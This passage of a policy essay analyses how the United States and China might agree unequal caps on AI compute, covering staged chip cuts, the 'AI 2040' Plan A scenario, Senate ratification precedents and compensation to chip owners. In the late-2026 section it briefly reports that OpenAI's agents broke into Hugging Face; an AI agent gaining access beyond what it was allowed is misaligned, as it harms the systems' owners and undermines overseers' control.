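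### Osgood's small steps

The American psychologist Charles Osgood described a method for such exchanges in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). He called it GRIT, for graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction. One state announces a series of small concessions, explains their purpose, and invites the other side to respond in kind. It must make each concession on the promised date, and none may weaken its ability to defend itself.

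Osgood wanted the first few steps to continue for a while even without a response, since a suspicious rival may take time to trust them. Larger steps would follow only if the rival matched the small ones. If the rival took advantage instead, the first state would resist at that point and could resume its steps later.

In June 1963 President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. Less than two months later, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such tests. They had been negotiating for years, so the announcement was only part of the reason they reached agreement.

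For AI, this method favours limiting the use of chips over scrapping them, at least at first. The follower would also have to take a risk equal to the leader's rather than cut the same number of chips. A state with 15 chips for every 100 of the leader's cannot match a cut of 30, but it can open a data centre to inspectors.

### Plan A

The AI Futures Project released *AI 2040* in July 2026 as a recommendation, not a prediction. Its deal between the United States and China, called Plan A, delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

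In *Executive summary*, by the blogger hardlyworking1, each country first declares its compute, the world then pauses new training runs, and training resumes after a long negotiation over shared rules. Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the scenario's text, writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the two states send auditors to the chip factories, which may supply only licensed customers. They use sales records and the size of data centres to find existing chips, and expect to trace 98.5% of them. They then move the chips to sites both can inspect. The monitoring equipment would take one or two years to develop.

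At this stage, neither state scraps chips, and developers keep training better models under a ceiling on capability. Both countries raise the ceiling at the same pace until the mid-2030s, then pause at about the level of the best human experts. Companies also have to disclose "everything but the model weights", as Kokotajlo puts it in Axios' *First look*.

The deal is meant to be reversible. The United States builds its new data centres in Mongolia and China builds its own in Canada, where the rival could easily seize them, but the owner would destroy the chips first. New chips would also stop working without regular codes from the rival. This is the scenario's "mutually assured compute destruction". Each state keeps a reserve in "cold storage", in proportion to what it had before the deal, so a breakdown should return both to roughly where they started. That assurance could make it easier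 for them to sign early, before either trusts the other.

Kokotajlo says that the United States would give up its lead in algorithms but keep its lead in compute. According to Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, though, the compute lead would shrink, as the American share of world compute falls from 80% before the deal to 35% in 2040 and China's rises from 8% to 20%. The ratio between them drops from ten to one to less than two to one, even though the United States scraps no chips. By the earlier formula, that would cut the lead that compute provides from about 11 months to under three.

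### Who settles a dispute?

A critic of *AI 2040* points out that the plan has detailed rules for monitoring and destroying compute, but hardly any for deciding what the two states may do with it. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning after its release. American regulators want to ban this, but Chinese regulators do not. The two presidents threaten each other until Xi agrees to a ban in both countries. The critic thinks governments would hesitate to sign a deal with no intermediate step between arguing and losing much of their economy.

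Kokotajlo replied that he would welcome a better procedure, and that even case-by-case bargaining would be better than the present race. That may be true for the world as a whole, but the leader also has to compare the deal with its own position. It would need to know which American projects could lead China to press the button.

The critic also worries that China might press it for other reasons. If the American economy depended more on AI chips than the Chinese one, destroying both countries' chips would hurt the United States more, and China could gain by starting the exchange. The cold-storage reserves give China a reason not to, because they would restore the ten-to-one American advantage. The exchange could therefore leave the United States poorer relative to China but further ahead in AI. China might be tempted if it mainly wanted an economic advantage, but it would have good reason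 to hold back if it feared American superintelligence.

Forethought has the opposite worry, that nobody would press the button. If the United States cheated, China would have to accept certain and enormous losses to punish it, and the Americans might already have copied their models elsewhere. Nuclear deterrence works because each side fears retaliation, but here that fear would discourage the state that is supposed to enforce the deal.

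The delay would make this failure more dangerous, because the plan lets compute grow about 100-fold by 2033. The project's researchers estimate that every tenfold increase makes a runaway burst of AI self-improvement about five times faster. A burst that would have lasted a year in 2030 would last about two weeks in 2033. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's co-authors, cites a colleague's estimate that such a deal has about a 50% chance of breaking down or seriously weakening within ten years.

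Forethought would therefore freeze chip production first and let capability grow slowly through better algorithms. If this proved wrong, the two states could build more chips later, whereas reversing Plan A would mean destroying data centres that people had come to rely on. Kokotajlo answers that nobody can uninvent an algorithm. Both are right about what is hard to undo, but a leader choosing the first step should probably prefer the freeze, since an early mistake about chips would be easier to correct.

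The timetable also looks optimistic. Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the scenario goes from immature prototypes to inspections in both countries in about three years. He expects Taiwan, the Netherlands and other states to bargain hard over their role. But Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start counting chips immediately if states let them in, while chips that report their own location would need new technology.

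### Starting at home

In August 2026 Kokotajlo said he partly wished the scenario had begun differently. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he suggests that the United States regulate AI at home first, then see what China does, and seek a deal if China races ahead. Many Americans already want strict rules whatever other countries do, so the United States need not wait for China.

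His tentative example is a rule requiring AI companies to use 80% of their compute to serve customers and 20% for research and training. He thinks they now use perhaps half for research and training, and that the rule would slow progress by 25 to 50%. Like ChinaTalk, he expects China to catch up only a little, because it would have less American work to copy. By the earlier formula, a cut from 50% to 20% would shorten American companies' lead from compute by about four months, or perhaps half that after accounting for copying.

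This comes close to an Osgood step. The United States would announce it openly, keep all its chips, and be able to reverse it within days. But unless American regulators let outsiders check the figures, China would have to take their word, and it is unlikely to be reassured by a concession it could not verify.

Washington would also have to decide whether the rule was a safety measure or an offer to China. It could let the rule expire after a year unless China adopted a similar one. But if American officials had defended the rule as necessary for American safety, China might doubt they would let it lapse, and see no need to match it.

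### A worked schedule

The schedule below is an invented example in which the leader starts with 100 units of compute and the follower with 15. One unit is 10,000 H100-equivalents, and the forbidden training run is the same size as in the earlier breakout example. At first, the leader cannot rule out that the follower has hidden another 15 units. Each cut takes effect only after inspectors confirm the follower's step. The fifth column shows the leader's exposure, and the last column shows the follower's.

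| Stage | Step that releases it | Leader's chips | Most the follower could have | Follower's possible stock as a share of the leader's | Leader's breakout time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Declarations | Both states list their sites and chips | 100 | 30 | 30% | 14 days |
| Freeze | Both admit inspectors to chip factories and stop adding chips | 100 | 30 | 30% | 14 days |
| First cut | Inspectors count chips at the follower's declared sites | 70 | 25 | 36% | 21 days |
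| Second cut | Follower accounts for smuggled and rented chips | 40 | 20 | 50% | 36 days |
| Third cut | Follower accepts short-notice visits to undeclared sites | 15 | 17 | 113% | 96 days |

If the leader cut to 15 units immediately after the declarations, the follower could have twice as many chips as the leader, compared with at most 13% more under the schedule. The follower agrees to the most intrusive visits only after the leader has given up 60 units.

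The freeze has to come before the cuts. Otherwise, Nvidia could replace all 85 of the leader's lost units in about two weeks, and the response window would keep shrinking while the two sides argued about the next stage.

The second cut could stall even if both governments wanted it. Kokotajlo warns that China may not know where all its smuggled chips are, and so could not prove that it had declared everything. Negotiators could let the leader keep one extra unit for each unit unaccounted for, so that a missing shipment would raise the leader's cap without ending the deal.

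The leader would be most tempted to stop before the last cut. By the earlier formula, its lead from compute falls from 8.9 months to 7.2 after the first cut, to 4.6 after the second, and to nothing after the third. A follower that expected the leader to stop at 40 would have little reason to accept short-notice visits. Equal proportional cuts would spread the loss more evenly. If the leader went from 100 to 53, then to 28 and finally to 15, it would lose about three months of its lead at each step.

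Inspectors will sometimes disagree about whether a state has completed a step. The simplest rule is for both states to stay at their current stage until the disagreement is settled. This would give them the intermediate response that Plan A lacks, and would at most delay them.

### Sealing or destroying the chips

The leader could destroy the chips it gives up, or disconnect them and store them under the follower's seals. The breakout times in the table assume it destroys them. Suppose instead that it stores them, and could break the seals and reinstall them all in 30 days while running its remaining chips.

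Sealing chips instead of destroying them makes no difference after the first cut, because the leader could finish the forbidden run in 21 days without the sealed chips. After the second cut, using the sealed chips would shorten breakout time only from 36 days to 32. After the third, it would shorten breakout time from 96 days to 40. The follower therefore has little reason to insist on destruction until the last stage.

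By then the leader has a strong reason to refuse. If the follower had two hidden units, it could finish the forbidden run in 85 days with its 17 units. A leader that had destroyed its chips would need 96 days, so it would lose even if it noticed at once. A leader with sealed chips would need 40 days, so it could take up to 45 days to detect the violation and still finish first. If that leader had cut to 15 units before any inspections, and the follower had hidden 15, the leader would have only about eight days to detect the violation.

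The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran used both methods. Iran put about 13,000 centrifuges into monitored storage and shipped about 11 tonnes of enriched uranium to Russia, and other governments lifted sanctions on the day inspectors confirmed these steps. After the United States left the deal in 2018 and restored its sanctions, Iran reinstalled some of the stored centrifuges, but it could not get the uranium back and had to enrich more.

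The two sides could also make the sealed chips slower to recover, for example by storing them far from any data centre. If reinstalling them took 60 days, the leader's breakout time after the last cut would rise from 40 days to about 65. But the time it has to detect a violation would fall from 45 days to about 20, so the leader would lose a day of warning for each day the follower gained.

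## What would make unequal terms acceptable at home?

A schedule that satisfied both governments could still fail in Washington. In the last example, the leader gives up 85% of its chips, and Congress, the armed forces and the companies that own the chips would all have a chance to block the schedule.

### Two negotiations at once

Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, describes international negotiations as a two-level game. A head of government negotiates with foreign leaders at one table and with legislators, officials and interest groups at home at another, and a move that makes sense at one table can be disastrous at the other.

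A country's win-set, in Putnam's term, is the set of deals its domestic players would accept. Two governments can agree only on a deal that is in both win-sets. Suppose China would let the United States have at most three times as much compute as China, and Congress would insist on at least twice as much. The negotiators can settle anywhere between two and three. If Congress raises its minimum to 2.5, the American negotiator will probably get better terms, because China can see that Congress would reject anything less. If Congress raises it to four, no deal is possible. The Carter administration used this kind of pressure in the Panama Canal talks, when the secretary of state warned the Panamanians that the treaty had to satisfy 67 senators.

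In Putnam's account, domestic approval depends on anyone who can block a deal in practice, such as a ministry or a trade union that refuses to cooperate, so it need not involve a vote. China therefore has a win-set (the range of deals that could win approval at home) too, though outsiders can't see its limits as easily.

A leader may also sign an agreement in good faith and then be unable to carry it out, which Putnam calls involuntary defection. If China admitted inspectors first and Congress then rejected the American cuts, China would have given up its secrecy for nothing. It would therefore want evidence of support in Congress before admitting inspectors.

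Putnam's main example, the 1978 Bonn summit, is more encouraging. Germany and Japan agreed to stimulate their economies, and the United States agreed to let domestic oil prices rise. A powerful minority in each government already wanted what the other countries were asking for, and the summit helped it win. American officials sometimes even invited their foreign counterparts to press them harder. A cap on compute would have a better chance if part of the American government already wanted to slow AI development for its own reasons.

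### Three ways to approve a deal

| Route | Who must approve | How it could end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Treaty | The president and two-thirds of the senators voting | The president withdraws, as from the INF Treaty in 2019 |
| Agreement backed by a statute | The president and a majority in each chamber, usually with 60 senators to end debate | The president may leave the agreement, but only Congress can repeal the law |
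| Executive agreement | The president alone | The next president can abandon it at once |

If all 100 senators vote, 34 can block a treaty. Senate approval therefore shows broad support, but it does not make a treaty permanent, because presidents have withdrawn from several without asking the Senate.

Congress would probably have to pass a statute to impose a cap, whichever route the president chose. The president has wide powers over exports but much weaker powers over what an American company computes at home. A 1961 law also requires a treaty or legislation for agreements that limit American armaments in a militarily significant way, though lawyers would argue over whether commercial chips are armaments.

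The U.S. Congress can authorise restraint before negotiators agree on it. When it approved new light cruisers and an aircraft carrier later in the 1920s, it allowed the president to suspend their construction if the country joined a further naval agreement. A law to speed up data centre construction could contain a similar clause. China would then know that the president had the power to at least freeze construction.

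### The price of a senator's support

Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, in *The Ratification Premium*, explain why some presidents pay more than others for the Senate's consent. In their model, each politician judges military spending by

payoff = (1 − m) + g × m/(m + r)

In the formula, m is the share of resources the country spends on its military, r is the rival's share, and g is how much the politician cares about prevailing over the rival, which is high for hawks and low for doves. The table applies the formula to an invented case in which the country spends 30% and its rival 10%.

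| Outcome | Dove (g = 0.5) | Hawk (g = 1.5) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No deal | 1.08 | 1.83 |
| Both cut by two-thirds | 1.28 | 2.03 |
| Both promise to cut by two-thirds, but the rival cheats | 1.15 | 1.65 |
| Common ceiling of 10% | 1.15 | 1.65 |

A dovish president does better with any of these deals than with none, even if the rival cheats, so senators who haven't seen his intelligence reports can't rely on his word that a deal is safe. A hawk's word is more reliable because he would sign only if he expected the rival to comply.

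The last two rows are identical because in both cases the country comes down to its rival's level while the rival gives up nothing. A hawk will see a common ceiling much like an equal-percentage deal that the rival had broken. Some doves might object too, because disarmament saves money in this model but a chip cap would cost money.

A dovish president can get around the problem by winning over a hawkish legislator who knows the subject. Kreps and colleagues show that this legislator's endorsement can persuade other senators even if they know the president paid for it, provided the endorser is hawkish enough. The payment is usually extra military spending in areas the treaty does not cover.

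In 1963 the American military feared that a ban on nuclear tests above ground would let the Soviet Union get ahead, or break the ban when the United States was unprepared. President Kennedy promised to continue underground tests, keep the weapons laboratories strong, stay ready to resume tests in the atmosphere, and improve detection of Soviet tests. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19, with help from Henry Jackson, a hawkish Democrat.

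Jackson was harder to satisfy in 1972. The first strategic arms accords included a five-year agreement that left the Soviet Union with more missiles than the United States, which had better technology, including missiles that could each hit several targets. This is a partial exception to the pattern in the other arms treaties, since the state ahead in quality accepted a lower number than its rival. Jackson went along with it in return for an amendment demanding equality in the next agreement. President Nixon also backed a new submarine and bomber, programs his adviser Henry Kissinger later said they were "determined to do anyway". The Senate approved the agreement by 88 to 2 and the House by 329 to 7.

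President Carter had to offer more to win support for the next agreement, SALT II. Senator Sam Nunn wanted defence spending to grow by 4 to 5% a year after inflation, while Carter had asked for 3%. Carter moved to about 4% in December 1979, but the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that month and he withdrew the treaty from the Senate. Three dovish senators had already urged him not to build up weapons that the treaty left out, a sign that a president who concedes too much to hawks can start to lose the support of doves.

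New START, signed in 2010, limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. President Obama offered $80 billion to modernise the American arsenal and later raised this to $85 billion over ten years. He also assured the Senate in writing that the treaty would not limit missile defence. Jon Kyl, the Republican he had courted most, still withdrew his support, and Bob Corker took over as the main Republican endorser. The treaty passed by 71 to 26, whereas a similar treaty signed by George W. Bush had passed unanimously.

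These assurances do not always work. In 1999 the Senate voted 51 to 48 against a treaty banning all nuclear tests, although President Clinton had offered safeguards much like Kennedy's.

### What the Senate objected to in 1997

In July 1997, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution opposing the kind of climate treaty that diplomats were about to finish in Kyoto. Although the resolution was not binding, the Clinton administration never sent the treaty to the Senate after signing it.

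The senators opposed new limits on emissions from rich countries unless developing countries also accepted specific commitments in the same period, but they did not insist on equal cuts. They also opposed any treaty that would seriously harm the American economy. This suggests that an unequal cap might be acceptable if China accepted a binding limit and inspections on the same timetable, even if China had to scrap far fewer chips. An agreement that exempted China until it caught up would probably meet the same opposition as Kyoto.

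| Fear | Assurance in an earlier case | Possible equivalent for chips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The rival breaks out suddenly | Readiness to resume nuclear tests, and better detection (1963) | A sealed reserve of chips, and more intelligence on Chinese data centres |
| Scientists lose their skills | Underground tests and strong laboratories (1963) | Permitted small experiments and funded safety research |
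| The United States is stuck with worse terms | A five-year limit, with equality next time (1972) | An expiry date and a promise of equal or better terms afterwards |
| The remaining forces decay | $85 billion for modernisation (2010) | Money for cyber defence and for military use of existing models |
| The rival has no obligations | None that satisfied the Senate (1997) | A Chinese limit that starts at the same time |

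Some of these assurances would worry China. A sealed reserve shortens the American breakout time, and with an expiry date China would know when the race may restart. Kreps and colleagues found no sign that Moscow objected to the defence spending that Carter and Obama promised, perhaps because it expected that spending. But the money was for other weapons or for maintaining permitted ones. Compute is useful for almost everything, so a president would struggle to find a large concession to the hawks that did not also weaken the cap.

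A chip cap also looks more like a trade deal than a nuclear treaty in the number of groups likely to lobby over it. Few companies or other interest groups lobby over nuclear treaties, and Kreps and colleagues warn that issues like trade are harder because many more groups demand something in return for their support.

### Who would lose from a cap

Cloud companies would lose most from a cap on the number of chips. Amazon, Microsoft and Google have bought or built huge numbers of chips and would be left with buildings and power contracts designed for more. AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their compute and would lose more from a limit on training, since they depend on having better models than their competitors. Nvidia and its suppliers would lose future sales, and their shareholders, including pension funds, would lose money.

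Regions that host data centres would lose tax revenue and construction work, but residents who have campaigned against the projects might be pleased.

Scher and colleagues accept that their draft treaty would impose costs on industry and financial markets. Researchers have studied these costs much less than inspection. Koopmanschap and Barten, for instance, compare ways to verify and enforce agreements but leave out legal, commercial and sovereignty frictions.

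### A $10 billion cluster

Suppose a company builds a $10 billion cluster and writes off the cost evenly over five years. After two years, the cluster is still worth $6 billion on the company's books. If a cap closes the cluster then, the company must write off that $6 billion at once.

Book value is a poor measure of the real loss, because the chips might sell for much less once faster ones are available, or earn much more if demand is strong. Suppose this cluster would earn $3 billion a year after running costs, with $2 billion from inference and $1 billion from training and research. That is $9 billion over its three remaining years. The table compares five arrangements, in billions of dollars and without interest.

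| Arrangement | Owner receives | Owner loses | Government pays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Close at once, no payment | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Buyout at book value | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Close after another 18 months | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0 |
| Inference only | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Inference, plus public contracts for safety work | 9 | 0 | 3 |

A buyout gives China the firmest assurance, because the chips are gone, but it is expensive. Half the American stock would be worth around $220 billion at 2025 prices, more than twice what Obama promised over ten years for New START. Book values would be only slightly lower, since most of the chips are new.

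A slower phase-in costs the government nothing directly. After another 18 months the book value has fallen to $3 billion, and a company that knows the closing date can plan for it. But China has to accept the American advantage for those 18 months, and the company will want to train as much as it can in that time. Limits on training would therefore have to start before the closures.

Letting companies keep their chips for inference looks like the best bargain for the United States. Scher and colleagues would allow this on monitored chips and think tamper-resistant controls could eventually permit more uses with fewer inspections. Scher and Thiergart suggest converting existing chips to inference through changes to their built-in software, better security and operating licences. Factories could also make chips specialised for inference, as some already do, but engineers would need to make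 sure these were bad enough at training. The table is based on an unchanged price for inference. If every company moved its training chips to inference at once, the price would probably fall, and the owners would earn less than $2 billion a year.

Public contracts could fill part of the gap. The government would rent the chips that companies could no longer use for training and give them to researchers who test models or improve defences against AI attacks. IFP favours this sort of shift. But safety researchers also train models, so inspectors would have to check that safety contracts were not funding forbidden training runs. If they could do that, companies that might have fought the cap would have a reason to keep it, because the government would be renting their chips.

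### When the government must pay

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property for public use, even under a treaty. Courts apply this rule most strictly when the government physically takes something, and in a 2015 case about raisins, the Supreme Court held that this covers movable goods as well as land. An order to hand over chips would therefore probably entitle their owners to payment.

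Owners have a weaker claim to compensation if they keep their property and the government only restricts how they use it. Courts then weigh the size of the loss, what the owner expected when investing, and the nature of the rule. In 1979 the Supreme Court found that a ban on selling eagle feathers, which owners could still keep, was not a taking. By this reasoning, a company that was banned from training but could still sell inference would probably get nothing. An order to destroy chips falls between seizure and a restriction on use, because the government might argue that it was removing a danger and not acquiring anything.

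Customers have even less protection. In 1923 the Supreme Court refused compensation to a company that lost a valuable steel contract because the government requisitioned the steel. A developer that rented chips from a cloud company could be in the same position. Congress can pay more than the Constitution requires, and might have to if it wants the industry's support.

### How the shipbuilders fared

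The 1922 naval treaty is a useful comparison because private yards were building some of the ships. Bethlehem Shipbuilding had begun the battleship *Massachusetts* at Quincy, Massachusetts, in April 1921. According to the Dictionary of American Naval Fighting Ships, work stopped on 8 February 1922, two days after governments signed the treaty, but the navy did not cancel the contract until 17 August 1923. The treaty took effect that same day, according to the Harding and Hughes conference papers. The government kept the option of finishing the ship until the other countries had committed themselves.

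The United States had less use for some of the other ships. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Washington (BB-47), construction canceled 1922* describes a battleship at Camden, New Jersey, that was nearly 76% complete. The navy used it for weapons tests and sank it in 1924.

Waiting cost the navy money because it had to pay private yards for the space the unfinished ships occupied and also faced contractors' claims, according to a newspaper report preserved by Utah Digital Newspapers. The government recovered some value by giving more than 60 of the ships' heavy guns to the army for coastal defence.

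On 1 July 1922 Congress passed a law that let the president cancel or modify contracts for the ships. He delegated these powers to the secretary of the navy by an order listed in UNT Libraries' *War-ships. Executive order*. The cancellations reached even small suppliers. In April 1923 the government cancelled a $25,110 contract with the Hoopes & Townsend Company for 186,000 pounds of rivets, and the dispute was still in court five years later (Judge Moss, Court of Claims, 1928).

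Contracts did not protect the yards from losing future work. *Ship Building 1921-23* reports that 11 of the country's 25 private shipyards closed between 1921 and 1928. A slump in merchant shipping was also to blame, as contracts for merchant ships fell from 178 to nine over the same years. Chipmakers would have customers outside AI, but could suffer similarly if a cap coincided with a fall in AI investment.

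The shipyards were in one respect easier to deal with than cloud companies would be, because the government had ordered the warships itself and could cancel them. It has no such right over chips that Amazon bought for its own use.

### Positions in late 2026

The Trump administration opposes a general slowdown. In September Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported, and the accord he signed that month with six technology companies was voluntary. But his administration has restricted individual models. Fortune (2026) reports that export controls forced Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks, and that officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. These decisions affected who could use finished models and put no limit on American compute.

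If Trump changed his mind, his earlier opposition could even make a cap easier to approve. Senators would find it hard to accuse him of wanting restraint for its own sake, just as they found it hard to accuse Nixon. This depends on senators seeing him as a hawk on China, and some critics already doubt that because he allowed sales of H200 chips there.

On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter. It had 1,134 signatures that day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and more than 1,300 when IFP counted them in August. The signers ask the US government to support an international effort to build the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". As Mowshowitz stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they want these tools ready for later use and are not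 asking anyone to slow down now.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, went further in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on pace, and global cooperation, and he committed Anthropic to admitting evaluators unilaterally. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to admit evaluators too. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry did not need a general slowdown and said Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns, ETV Bharat reported.

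Members of Congress worry about AI for different reasons, and their worries do not amount to support for a cap. In July 2025 senators voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an investigation of OpenAI after its agents broke into Hugging Face, but he has also proposed cutting American AI ties with China. Such a senator would be hard to win over to an agreement with Beijing, so his endorsement would be convincing. Others have proposed banning new AI data centres, which IFP criticises because it would slow AI research and rule out using new AI resources to solve other problems.

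### Slower, but by how much more than China?

The public seems to favour caution. In a 2025 Gallup survey for the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, 80% of adults wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if it meant developing AI capabilities more slowly. Only 9% wanted the fastest possible development even if it meant reducing those rules.

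The question did not mention China or chips. Someone could want safety rules and still refuse to let a rival catch up. Pollsters do not appear to have published any survey on whether Americans would accept a deeper cut than China's. In such a poll, "Should the United States scrap more AI chips than China?" would probably get a very different answer from "Should both countries stop training more powerful AI, with inspectors in each, if the United States had to scrap more chips?"

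The other statements have the same gap. Tens of thousands of people signed a call in late 2025 to prohibit superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably", but the call includes no terms for dividing the burden. Anthropic wants a slower frontier and a longer American lead. IFP supports preparing for pacing, but one of its conditions is that policies should not systematically disadvantage more cautious companies and countries. A cap that let China overtake the United States would violate that condition, and even an equal cap on both countries might.

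Public opinion could also change once people saw the drawbacks. Kreps and colleagues cite a Pew survey from December 2010 in which most Americans supported New START but 83% had heard little or nothing about it. A chip cap would attract far more attention because it would affect share prices and AI services people use every day.

Supporters might do better to emphasise what people would keep. Kokotajlo told Semafor that his group, which wrote *AI 2040*, are "not exactly de-growthers". Semafor's columnist thinks that existing AI could support years of growth even if companies stopped improving it, and that a message about prosperity might win more support for a pause than fear has. He also compares the plan to a fairy tale, because world leaders in it put aside politics and greed. A cap that left existing services running and compensated chip owners would depend less on their doing so, but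 a president would still have to explain why the United States had given up more than China.
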